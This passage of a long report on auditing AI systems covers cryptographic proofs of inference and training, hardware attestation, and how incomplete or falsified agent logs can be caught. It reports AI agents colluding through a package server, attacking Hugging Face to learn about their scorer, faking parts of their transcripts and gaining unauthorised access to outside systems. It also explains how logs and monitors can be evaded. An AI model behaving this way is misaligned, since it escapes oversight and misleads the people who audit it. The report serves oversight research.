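| Model tested | 32 billion parameters, all used for every token | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion used for each token |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What one proof checks | Every token of the reply, the random choices and the ending | One token, by default |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 44 tokens a second | About 110 tokens a second |
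| Cost relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |
| Proof size | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 19 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The two teams used different GPUs, and each compared its proving time with the time its own implementation took to run its own model, so the resulting ratios don't show which system is more efficient.

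A window of 1,024 tokens is enough for many test questions but short for an agent. The agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the email thread it is answering could easily take up several thousand tokens.

FlashProve's integer model has the same kind of mismatch as Sable's. Its top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Solberg notes that the team didn't report how the integer model performs on tasks.

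Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and each commitment can hide them for only about 16 million requests. At one request per record, an operator with a million records a quarter could use the same commitment for four years. A busy public service would use it up much sooner, and the auditor would then need evidence that the next commitment covers the same model.

The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that the protocol is sound and keeps the weights hidden. But the program that operators would run is separate from the protocol. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and suggests comparing them by hand. Constantin (2026) calls the release "intermediate progress", which is more accurate than the article's title, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI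 model really answered you*.

### Checking parts of the calculation that customers received

*TopLoc* needs less computation, but the operator must let the auditor hold the model's weights. It records short fingerprints of the model's intermediate results as the model runs in floating point. The auditor then runs the same model on the same text and checks that its fingerprints are close enough to the recorded ones.

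*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, proposes a way to check the floating-point model without revealing it. The server runs as usual and records its intermediate results. The operator then commits to these results, and a hash of the commitment selects random blocks of the calculation. The operator proves in zero knowledge that each selected block is correct to within a rounding tolerance. Each check starts from the block's own recorded inputs, so rounding differences don't build up from one layer to the next.

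Song also identifies a leak in systems that use an integer version. If the operator can't produce a proof when the two versions disagree, each failure reveals something about the hidden calculation. An outsider can exploit this by sending enough prompts.

Random checks catch only large amounts of cheating. With Song's default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. If half or more of the calculation is wrong, each check misses the problem at most half the time, so the probability that all 105 checks miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The system needs this many checks because a cheating operator can privately try new commitments until the hash selects only good blocks. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the operator's chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹.

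These settings should catch a provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model, since that makes nearly every block wrong. They wouldn't catch an operator that changed one N to Y in a model's output. Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output. If the threshold were lowered from a half to a tenth, each proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation, and the system would still miss a single changed token.

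The system is at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, with weaker security settings than those described above.

### Test scores for a hidden model

An auditor often wants a score over many test cases rather than a proof of one reply. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could prove such a score without revealing the model's weights. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test sequences, as Luck and colleagues recommend. The auditor also decides beforehand what to measure and which scores are acceptable.

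The standard score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The developer calculates it by adding up −ln(probability) over all the tokens, using the probability the model gave to each token in the text. If the model gives every token in a 100-token passage a probability of one half, the loss is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.

An unusually low loss on a passage from an unpublished book suggests that the developer trained the model on it. A difference in loss between texts about two groups of people may indicate unfair treatment. For a safety test, an auditor can measure the probability the model assigns to refusing a dangerous request, but this doesn't show what the model would write if it didn't refuse.

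On sequences of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These timings cover only selected operations, so a complete proof would take longer. The system uses an integer copy of the weights, so the score may differ slightly from the served model's.

The method doesn't directly prove anything about training, although the paper's title calls it a "proof of training". A developer could train a model on stolen data, commit to the finished model, and still prove that it achieved an excellent score.

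### Proofs about a training run

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because training repeats an even larger calculation many times. VeriLoRA, an earlier system, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters. One earlier estimate put the overhead of proving a leading company's training run at about 500,000 times, which would come to about $50 trillion for a run that costs $100 million.

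In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed committing to the calculation during the run and proving only a random selection of steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results from each layer, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain.
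3. Monitoring devices record hashes of the data that pass between the machines.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain, so that the developer can't change it, and then reveals a random seed that selects the steps to check.
5. The developer reruns those steps and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

The monitoring devices provide a second source of records besides the developer. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place. The auditor owns the devices in the stronger version of the design, while the weaker version uses the developer's own network cards running signed software.

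This design would check the original floating-point calculation, unlike Sable and FlashProve. The developer would have to make its GPUs add numbers in the same order every time, which accounts for most of the estimated overhead of 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run.

The new figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier estimate because it covers only the extra work during training, not the work of making the proofs. It also depends on small tests, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base the overhead of a fixed order on a model with 7 billion parameters running on eight GPUs. For one common way of splitting a large model across GPUs, existing methods of fixing the order would reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%, and the design relies on someone writing better software.

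If a developer used forbidden data in 1% of its steps, checking 300 random steps would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it did so in only one step out of a million, the same check would find it about 0.03% of the time.

The developer also has to store many copies of the model's weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy takes about 810 GB, so copies from the last 100 steps take about 81 TB. To check an older step, the developer would have to keep many more copies or repeat part of the run from a saved point.

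Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and they list thirteen open problems. Their design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), both of which they say are increasingly important for the most capable models.

If developers could prove what a model computed, they could show that a run stayed below a legal limit on computation, or that it used only data that had passed a certain filter. They still couldn't rule out a second run on machines the auditor didn't know about.

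### Hardware attestation

Attestation is a cheaper way to show what a model computed, because a processor vouches for the program and nobody has to prove each multiplication. The operator runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to keep out even the machine's owner. An auditor can then check which program is running:

1. The processor hashes the program as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
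2. The auditor sends a new random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number, using a key that the chip maker vouches for.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the chip maker's public key.
5. The auditor compares the measurement with the hash of the published code.

The last step works only if the auditor can turn the published source code into a byte-for-byte identical program. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that public logs can store the reports and code changes, so that an auditor can check later what ran on a particular day. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all make suitable hardware. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the approach to keep users' prompts private.

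An operator and an auditor could use the same hardware for a confidential evaluation. The operator would send its encrypted weights to the protected area, and the auditor would do the same with its test questions. The program would run the test and put the score in the signed report, along with hashes of the weights and the questions. Without those hashes, the operator could attach a genuine report to an invented score.

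Besides needing less computation, this has two advantages over a zero-knowledge proof. The model can run in its usual floating-point format, so the auditor can test the version that customers use. The operator also never sees the questions, so the auditor may be able to reuse them. But the result applies to customers only if the operator runs its public service in the same kind of protected area, with a report that contains the same hash of the weights.

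Attestation could also protect an agent's log. If the harness created its signing key inside the protected area and never released it, a manager who changed record 417 couldn't sign the new version. But the harness would still sign a false approval if someone entered one.

The auditor has to trust the chip maker instead of the operator. According to Song, the maker must keep its master keys safe and its built-in software free of serious flaws, and the chip must not leak secrets through side channels, such as the time an operation takes. Attestation also limits the operator to certain chips, which Song notes don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also see a problem for international agreements, because a government may not want to rely on a few foreign companies for its evidence.

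Someone also has to read the program, because a report that correctly identifies it doesn't show that it is safe. A program that secretly copied every prompt to another server would still have a valid measurement. The auditor should also check that the program loads the weights it reports and treats test questions the same way as customers' requests.

Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to defeat its protection. noze reports that the stated protection for Nvidia's H100 chips does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. The operator often owns the machine, so the auditor may prefer to run the evaluation in a data centre that neither of them controls.

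## Whether an unaltered record is complete and true

An operator using all of these tools can show an auditor one million records that nobody has altered. The records have reliable dates, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that every external email in the log has an approval. The auditor still doesn't know whether the agents sent emails that are missing from the log, or whether the approvals are genuine.

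Zhao and colleagues prove that an operator's own records can't show that nothing is missing, however well cryptography protects them.

### Two histories with the same log

Take an agent whose log for March contains two external emails, A and B, each with a valid approval. At least two histories fit this log:

| | Emails the agent sent | Emails in its log | Did a person approve every email? |
|---|---|---|---|
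| History 1 | A and B | A and B | Yes |
| History 2 | A, B and an unapproved email, C | A and B | No |

An auditor who reads only the log has the same evidence in both histories, so any fixed decision rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1. Zhao and colleagues call a rule sound if it never gives either of these verdicts wrongly, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" here.

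The argument applies to a log of any length. If the agent could always have sent one more unapproved email without changing any independent record, no sound rule can ever classify the claim as supported.

Signatures don't help, because the agent's team signs the same two entries in both histories. The hash chain over those entries and any root that an outsider holds are also the same. Zero-knowledge proofs about the log don't help either, because the operator computes them from the same two entries.

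If a mail gateway logs each delivery, the auditor can use its log to distinguish the histories, because the log contains two emails in history 1 and three in history 2. The proof assumes that this log is accurate and that the agent's team can't change it. Even then, the auditor needs a reason to believe that no email can bypass the gateway. An agent that can open a web browser might send C from a webmail account, and neither log would contain it.

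Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence. If the approval log is complete and doesn't cover even one email the agent sent, the claim is false in every history that fits the records, however many other records are missing.

This result assumes that the agent's team never logs an email that the agent didn't send. The assumption is reasonable for unapproved emails, since a team has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but it has more reason to invent reassuring entries, such as approvals.

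### The fourth email

In Zhao and colleagues' constructed case, the agent's log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the gateway delivered four. The authorization server has no approval for the fourth.

The verdict on the fourth email is "undecidable", although it looks like a violation. The March claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and the gateway recorded only the account, which other people can also use. If the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent the email. If the agent did send it, and the server's log is complete, the email would contradict the claim.

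The email to press@example.net, tx-23, did contradict the claim, because the agent's log showed that it had sent the email. The operator would have got a better verdict if the agent had never logged it, so operators have a reason to let unapproved emails go unlogged unless the gateway identifies the sender. Zhao and colleagues also suggest having the gateway check for an approval before it delivers anything, which would stop an unapproved email instead of only recording it.

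Financial auditors test occurrence and completeness by searching in opposite directions. For occurrence, they start with entries in the books and look for outside evidence. For completeness, they start with outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation of an order, and look for it in the books. An auditor who picks emails from the agent's log and looks for them in the gateway's log is testing only occurrence. Even checking every email in the agent's log this way would not reveal the fourth one. To test completeness, the auditor also has to start from the gateway's log and look for each delivery in the agent's.

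An agent's record is hard to check for completeness and truth because usually only the harness records every action. To make it harder for actions to bypass the log, *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway for tool calls in attested hardware, so that an outsider could check that the gateway's code was unmodified. The researchers haven't built this, and they note that someone might still steal the attestation key or find a route around the protected area.

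### Hash chains on 28 false logs

The impossibility result shows only that a log *could* be incomplete. *Hearsay* tests real agent software by running five coding-agent harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from companies' live systems, and six came from a standard set of software bugs. Each harness tried each task twice, for at most seven minutes. The researchers used models from three companies, but ran only three of the harnesses with the third company's model, GPT-5.5, for a total of 364 runs.

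Their audit of sixteen frameworks, which included these five, looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only an append-only log written by the software. A language model judged each framework and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The people who checked a sample of the wider audit didn't check this part.

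To test whether a hash chain would help, the researchers added one to a harness called aider and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a statement the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because aider had hashed exactly what it wrote.

Another harness, SWE-agent, produced incomplete logs without any tampering. If a model's reply contains several tool calls, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, the logs lacked at least one tool call in 19 of 28 runs, and 37 of the 412 calls were missing overall.

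SWE-agent had rejected at least 35 of those 37 calls, so the logs may still be a fair account of what the agent did, but they are a poor account of what the model tried to do. If a model had tried to email a journalist and the harness had rejected the call because of its formatting, an auditor would want to know.

Across all 365 unaltered logs that the researchers checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. (The total is one more than the number of runs because it includes an interrupted attempt.)

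### What careful readers miss

An auditor might hope to spot a problem by reading closely. Researchers made one careful change to each of 115 logs, then gave the original and altered versions to separate readers.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

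Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also raised false alarms on two clean logs in five.

Missing text was especially hard to notice. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek whether aider's logs were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse, calling 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 honest ones unfaithful. A stronger model might catch more clumsy edits, but no reader can detect a clean omission from the log alone.

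The models were good at diagnosing what had gone wrong in a run, identifying the software fault in 74% to 91% of the first set of runs. But they overestimated how well the log supported their answers. They had to quote their evidence and mark which quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, and the share they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who uses a language model to review logs should therefore not rely on the model's assessment of its own evidence.

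### A second writer outside the harness

Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so the researchers put a second writer at both points:

1. A proxy copies every request that the harness sends to the model, and every reply.
2. Another program records every process that starts, every file that changes, and each process's exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded.
3. Both write to a ledger outside the harness, with a hash chain and public timestamps.
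4. After the run, a script compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. Text that appears only in the ledger points to an omission. Text that appears only in the log points to an invented or altered entry.

The system takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. It caught all 28 of aider's false logs. The researchers then tried harder tests:

| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
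|---|---|---|
| First model, with the original log available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Second model, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the 37 false alarms had one harmless cause. The output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the ledger didn't contain it. The researchers had planned an exemption for this in one log format and extended it to two more after seeing the results. The tests with GPT-5.5 are better evidence because the researchers set every rule before the runs.

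The comparison found differences in 15 of the 84 clean logs, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had really left out. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 clean logs with the ledger from a different task, and the script flagged every one.

With no false alarms in 140 clean logs, the true rate could still be about 2%. An operator with 100,000 runs a quarter might then have to explain 2,000 false alarms.

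The ledger needs to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. The researchers' version held 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the system kept each rewrite. The proxy took about a thousandth of a second per model call.

### What the second writer can't check

A harness can falsify what the model sees as well as what the auditor sees. In 14 runs, the researchers set a harness to change any failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The test failed in 11 of those runs, and each time the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the false pass. The exit code revealed the change all 11 times, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering. But the ledger keeps only the exit code and not the process's output, so a harness could still misreport what a successful command had printed.

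The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add 100 false entries that would pass. None of the 65 entries with new wording passed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run did. A one-line repair that made the rule stricter stopped this. In the second round, the attacking model failed in all 50 attempts, even though it had information about the repair. The stricter rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

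The most important gap for the email claim is that the comparison ignores the prompts in a log, because nobody outside the harness witnesses what a user types. If an employee approves an email by typing "yes, send it" in the chat window, the second writer can't confirm that she did, and the harness could log those words even if she never typed them.

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for approvals. If only the agent's team records an approval, no sound rule can establish that a person gave it. The authorization server solves this if another team runs it, but the proof assumes that whoever is signed in owns the account. Even a genuine approval doesn't show that the person understood what she was approving, so the auditor has to ask her.

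In these tests, the researchers trusted whoever ran the ledger. An operator that ran its own ledger could rewrite it to match a false log. To check the ledger, they asked the company that supplied the model for its stored copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same results when it used the company's copies. For the two harnesses tested later, the company returned copies of only 73% of the calls.

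That check works for a law firm whose agent uses another company's model, but not for an AI developer that runs agents on its own model, because the developer would supply both accounts. The developer's auditor would need records from an outside source, such as a mail provider or cloud host. The tests also covered only short coding tasks, so they don't show how well the method works for an agent that handles email for weeks.

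### Comparing two accounts without reading them

The script in *Hearsay* needs readable copies of both accounts. Its ledger contains every prompt and reply, so installing one would create a second store of the operator's most confidential material. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record contain only the fields needed for the decision rule, with limits on who can read it and for how long. For the email claim, the gateway could keep the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending program, but not the message.

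A person or program still has to compare those fields. Neither paper tested a comparison that hides both accounts from the auditor, so the possible designs are inferences from how the tools work.

One design would match keyed hashes. The operator and an outside mail provider would share a secret key, *k*, and compute a value for every external email:

*t* = H(*k*, message ID, recipient, attachment)

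The operator would put *t* in its log and publish the root. The provider would then send its own list of values to the auditor, who would look for each one in the operator's log. In Zhao and colleagues' case, the provider's list would have four values and the log would have only three of them. The auditor would learn how many emails the agent's account had sent and that one was missing from the log. The auditor would not learn who received the missing email. Because every email has its own message ID, two emails to the same person would have different values.

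The order is important. If the operator saw the provider's list before publishing its root, it could add the missing email to its log.

Matching hashes would probably work well for short, well-defined fields such as an address, but poorly for longer text. The *Hearsay* script ignores differences in spacing, and one of the harnesses it checks shortens long files before saving them. A difference in spacing or a shortened file would make the hashes mismatch, and the auditor couldn't read the text to find the cause.

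Attested hardware could run a more tolerant comparison. The operator and the provider would each send an encrypted log to a program in a protected area of the hardware, and the program would report only the number of unmatched entries and their positions. It should also recompute the root of the operator's log, so that the operator couldn't submit a copy altered for the comparison. The program would be a few hundred lines long, which is short enough for the auditor to read.

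False alarms would then reduce confidentiality, because the operator would have to open each flagged log to explain the mismatch. It would have opened about a third of its logs at the rate in the second test. At the rate in the tests with GPT-5.5, the only honest logs it would have opened were those with real gaps.

A simpler option is to let the mail provider do the comparison. It has already handled the emails, so it would learn little from a list of those in the agent's log. It could tell the auditor how many deliveries were missing from that list. The provider would have to agree to do this, and the auditor would have to trust it not to underreport the number to protect a customer.

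### Crypto exchanges and the debts they leave out

Cryptocurrency exchanges face the same problem with money. An exchange holds its customers' deposits, and it is solvent if its assets are worth at least as much as it owes. After the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, others began publishing "proofs of reserves" to reassure customers. Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, describe how a full proof works:

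1. The exchange publishes a commitment to all its customers' balances, and each customer can check that the commitment includes hers.
2. The exchange proves that the balances add up to no more than a certain total.
3. It proves that it owns at least that much.

Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, uses a Merkle tree of balances and a zero-knowledge proof of their total. The proof guarantees that the total is right for the balances in the tree, but not that the tree contains every balance, so an insolvent exchange can hide a debt by leaving it out.

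The customers act as second writers, because each knows what the exchange owes her. Earlier researchers argued that only a small share of customers, such as 0.05%, need to check. If customers decide at random whether to check, an exchange that leaves out 10,000 of them has a 99.3% chance of getting caught, but one that leaves out a single very rich customer has only a 0.05% chance.

The exchange can also choose whom to leave out. It can try to predict which customers won't check, or make a deal with one. Suppose it owes $100 million and has only $80 million. It asks Alice, who has $20 million in her account, to skip the check and let it record her balance as zero. In return, she can withdraw her money before anyone else. If she agrees, the committed balances add up to $80 million, and every proof verifies.

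Mohamed and Karame consider this deal risk-free for Alice, because she can change her mind at any time, run the check and complain that the exchange cheated her. They probably understate her risk, since she may not get her money back from a bankrupt exchange even if she wins her complaint. But the deal is still attractive enough that it would be a poor assumption that every customer will check honestly.

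Their solution is to require a customer's signature for every change to her balance, so auditors can check that the exchange hasn't changed any balance without permission. Alice would have to sign away her $20 million and couldn't later claim to be a victim. This works because the exchange starts from a balance it has already published. Requiring signatures wouldn't expose an unlogged email, because the email has no earlier entry that somebody would need permission to change.

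Many published reports have been weaker than a full proof. In PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), staff at the US regulator of audit firms warned that these reports probably don't examine what an exchange owes or whether it borrowed the assets. The reports also cover only a single moment, so the assets could be gone the next day. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) adds that firms could lend each other assets just long enough for each to pass.

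Companies also exaggerated what the checks established. The accounting firm Mazars did a partial review of Binance's books in 2022, and Binance's chief executive called it "audited proof" of reserves. Mazars stopped working for crypto clients after public criticism, according to The Block's *SEC official warns accounting firms about legal liability for crypto 'audits'*. In *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work*, the chief accountant of the SEC, the US securities regulator, described exchanges that presented such partial reviews as audits. An AI company could do the same by advertising "verified logs" after an auditor checked only the hashes. The auditor's contract could prevent this by requiring any public statement to name the independent record, if there was one.

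Exchanges also decide when to publish. After a large theft in October 2026, Binance (2026) released a new snapshot of its reserves and said that the full zero-knowledge proof would take 40 to 50 hours to compute. Crypto.com hasn't published a proof since December 2022, according to *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* (Wise, 2026). An old proof doesn't cover later years, which is another reason for an AI operator to publish its roots on a fixed schedule.

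### Why a commitment to a false record is still useful

Alice can complain later because the exchange has committed to a balance of zero for her and can't change that figure once she produces her account statement. Similarly, an AI operator that commits early to a false record can't change it once someone produces evidence against it.

Suppose nobody approved record 417, but the harness wrote that a named manager approved it at 09:03 on 14 January. The operator publishes the log's root an hour later. In April, the manager tells the auditor that she was on a plane without internet access at that time, and the airline confirms it.

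Because the root was published, the operator can't change the approver to someone who was in the office, or move the approval to the afternoon, without being detected. It has to defend the record as written. In January it didn't know who would ask about the email, which details they would check, or what other documents existed. A false record has to be consistent with all of those documents, and each name, time and attachment it includes is another detail that could turn out to be wrong.

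The commitment also limits what an operator can do about an omission. If the operator has committed to a log with three emails and the gateway's log contains four, the operator can't insert the fourth with an invented approval. It has to explain why the email is missing.

Integrity also helps the auditor prove violations. Without the agent's own entry for tx-23, the auditor would have had only a delivery from a shared account as evidence, as with the fourth email. If an outsider already holds the log's root, the operator can't later delete such a damaging entry without detection.

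An honest operator benefits too. If a customer alleges that the operator invented an approval after receiving a complaint, a root that predates the complaint shows that the record already existed.

All of this depends on other evidence surviving and reaching the auditor. The manager might be afraid to speak, or the mail provider might delete its delivery logs after a month. An auditor can reduce the second risk by asking the provider, at the start of the audit period, to keep those logs and publish commitments to them. The provider could not then change the logs to suit either side.

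A contradiction shows that at least one account is wrong, but not which one. The gateway's clock could be off, or the manager could have misremembered the day. Even when the operator's record is clearly wrong, the cause may be an ordinary fault. SWE-agent's logs lacked tool calls because of how its developers wrote the software. An auditor who found a similar gap would have to rule out that kind of cause before accusing anyone of hiding something.

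## Choosing between cryptographic proof and confidential inspection

An auditor usually can't tell an ordinary fault from a cover-up without reading the records and talking to the people who made them. In confidential inspection, the main alternative to cryptographic proof, the auditor does both from the start. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, reads what the operator provides, and publishes conclusions but withholds most of the evidence.

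METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has worked this way with several developers. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage their users' work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The organization's investigation at OpenAI in 2026 went much further, and METR published the terms along with the findings.

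### The records OpenAI provided

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a server that supplied software packages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work.

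Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they examined:

- 1.2 million entries from the package server, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the models' raw reasoning

They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents.

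The agreement listed seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, although the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that. The review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The team's private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

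### Findings that nobody had specified

A zero-knowledge proof verifies a claim that someone specified in advance. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Logs don't record motive, so the researchers had to infer it from the agents' messages and reasoning.

The team also found that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". About 7% of the transcripts contained fakes like this. If OpenAI had hashed each entry as it arrived, it would have committed to the fake output, and every later check would have passed. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

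Preparing for an inspection can also uncover records that an earlier search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests, and it reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, staff found a further set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A zero-knowledge proof that the first 141,000 transcripts contained exactly three incidents could have been valid, but it would not have revealed the fourth, which was outside that set.

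An inspector can also judge whether withheld material matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. They thought the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A cryptographic commitment to the internal report could have proved that Anthropic hadn't changed it since, but not that the missing examples were important.

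The same report contained a smaller discrepancy between its public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

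Inspectors can also gather their own evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it drew partly on its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and an operator can't edit those measurements.

### Whose permission the auditor needs

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But the public may never hear of a vetoed review, so published reviews don't show how often companies use such a right.

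The terms improved for the November review. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing text. Anthropic also shared extensive data besides the report. The October reviewers had only the report, so they were largely assessing Anthropic's description of its evidence.

An auditor that wants to be invited back may also soften its own report. Wijk and colleagues worried that a damaging report might discourage other companies from bringing in outsiders. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

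Readers may also credit an inspector with checks it never made. In its own technical report on the incident, OpenAI mentioned that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its analysis. But the investigators hadn't seen the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

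Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The argument about independence is less consistent with what METR has published. In its October review, a month after Gyges wrote, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's criticism can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report's public version. Still, only a legal right of access, such as the one the EU's AI Office has, would stop a company from ending an inspection it didn't like.

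Ajeya Cotra, one of the OpenAI investigators, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cryptographic proof is of little use for such questions because it needs an exact claim. An inspector can at least offer a judgement, but Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements whose evidence they can't see.

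Inspection also risks leaks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so one small organisation was dealing with four competitors at once. Inspecting records at the operator's offices makes files harder to copy, but inspectors still remember what they read.

### Too much to read

Many of the OpenAI transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the incident used.

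The AI assistants helping with the investigation made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another summarised a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. They say they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI help.

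If an auditor working under a confidentiality agreement uses the operator's model to inspect the records, the public has to trust that model as well as the auditor. The auditor could reduce this risk by using another company's model, but then either the operator has to let that company receive its records, or the auditor has to run a model with public weights on a machine the operator accepts.

### Adding commitments to an inspection

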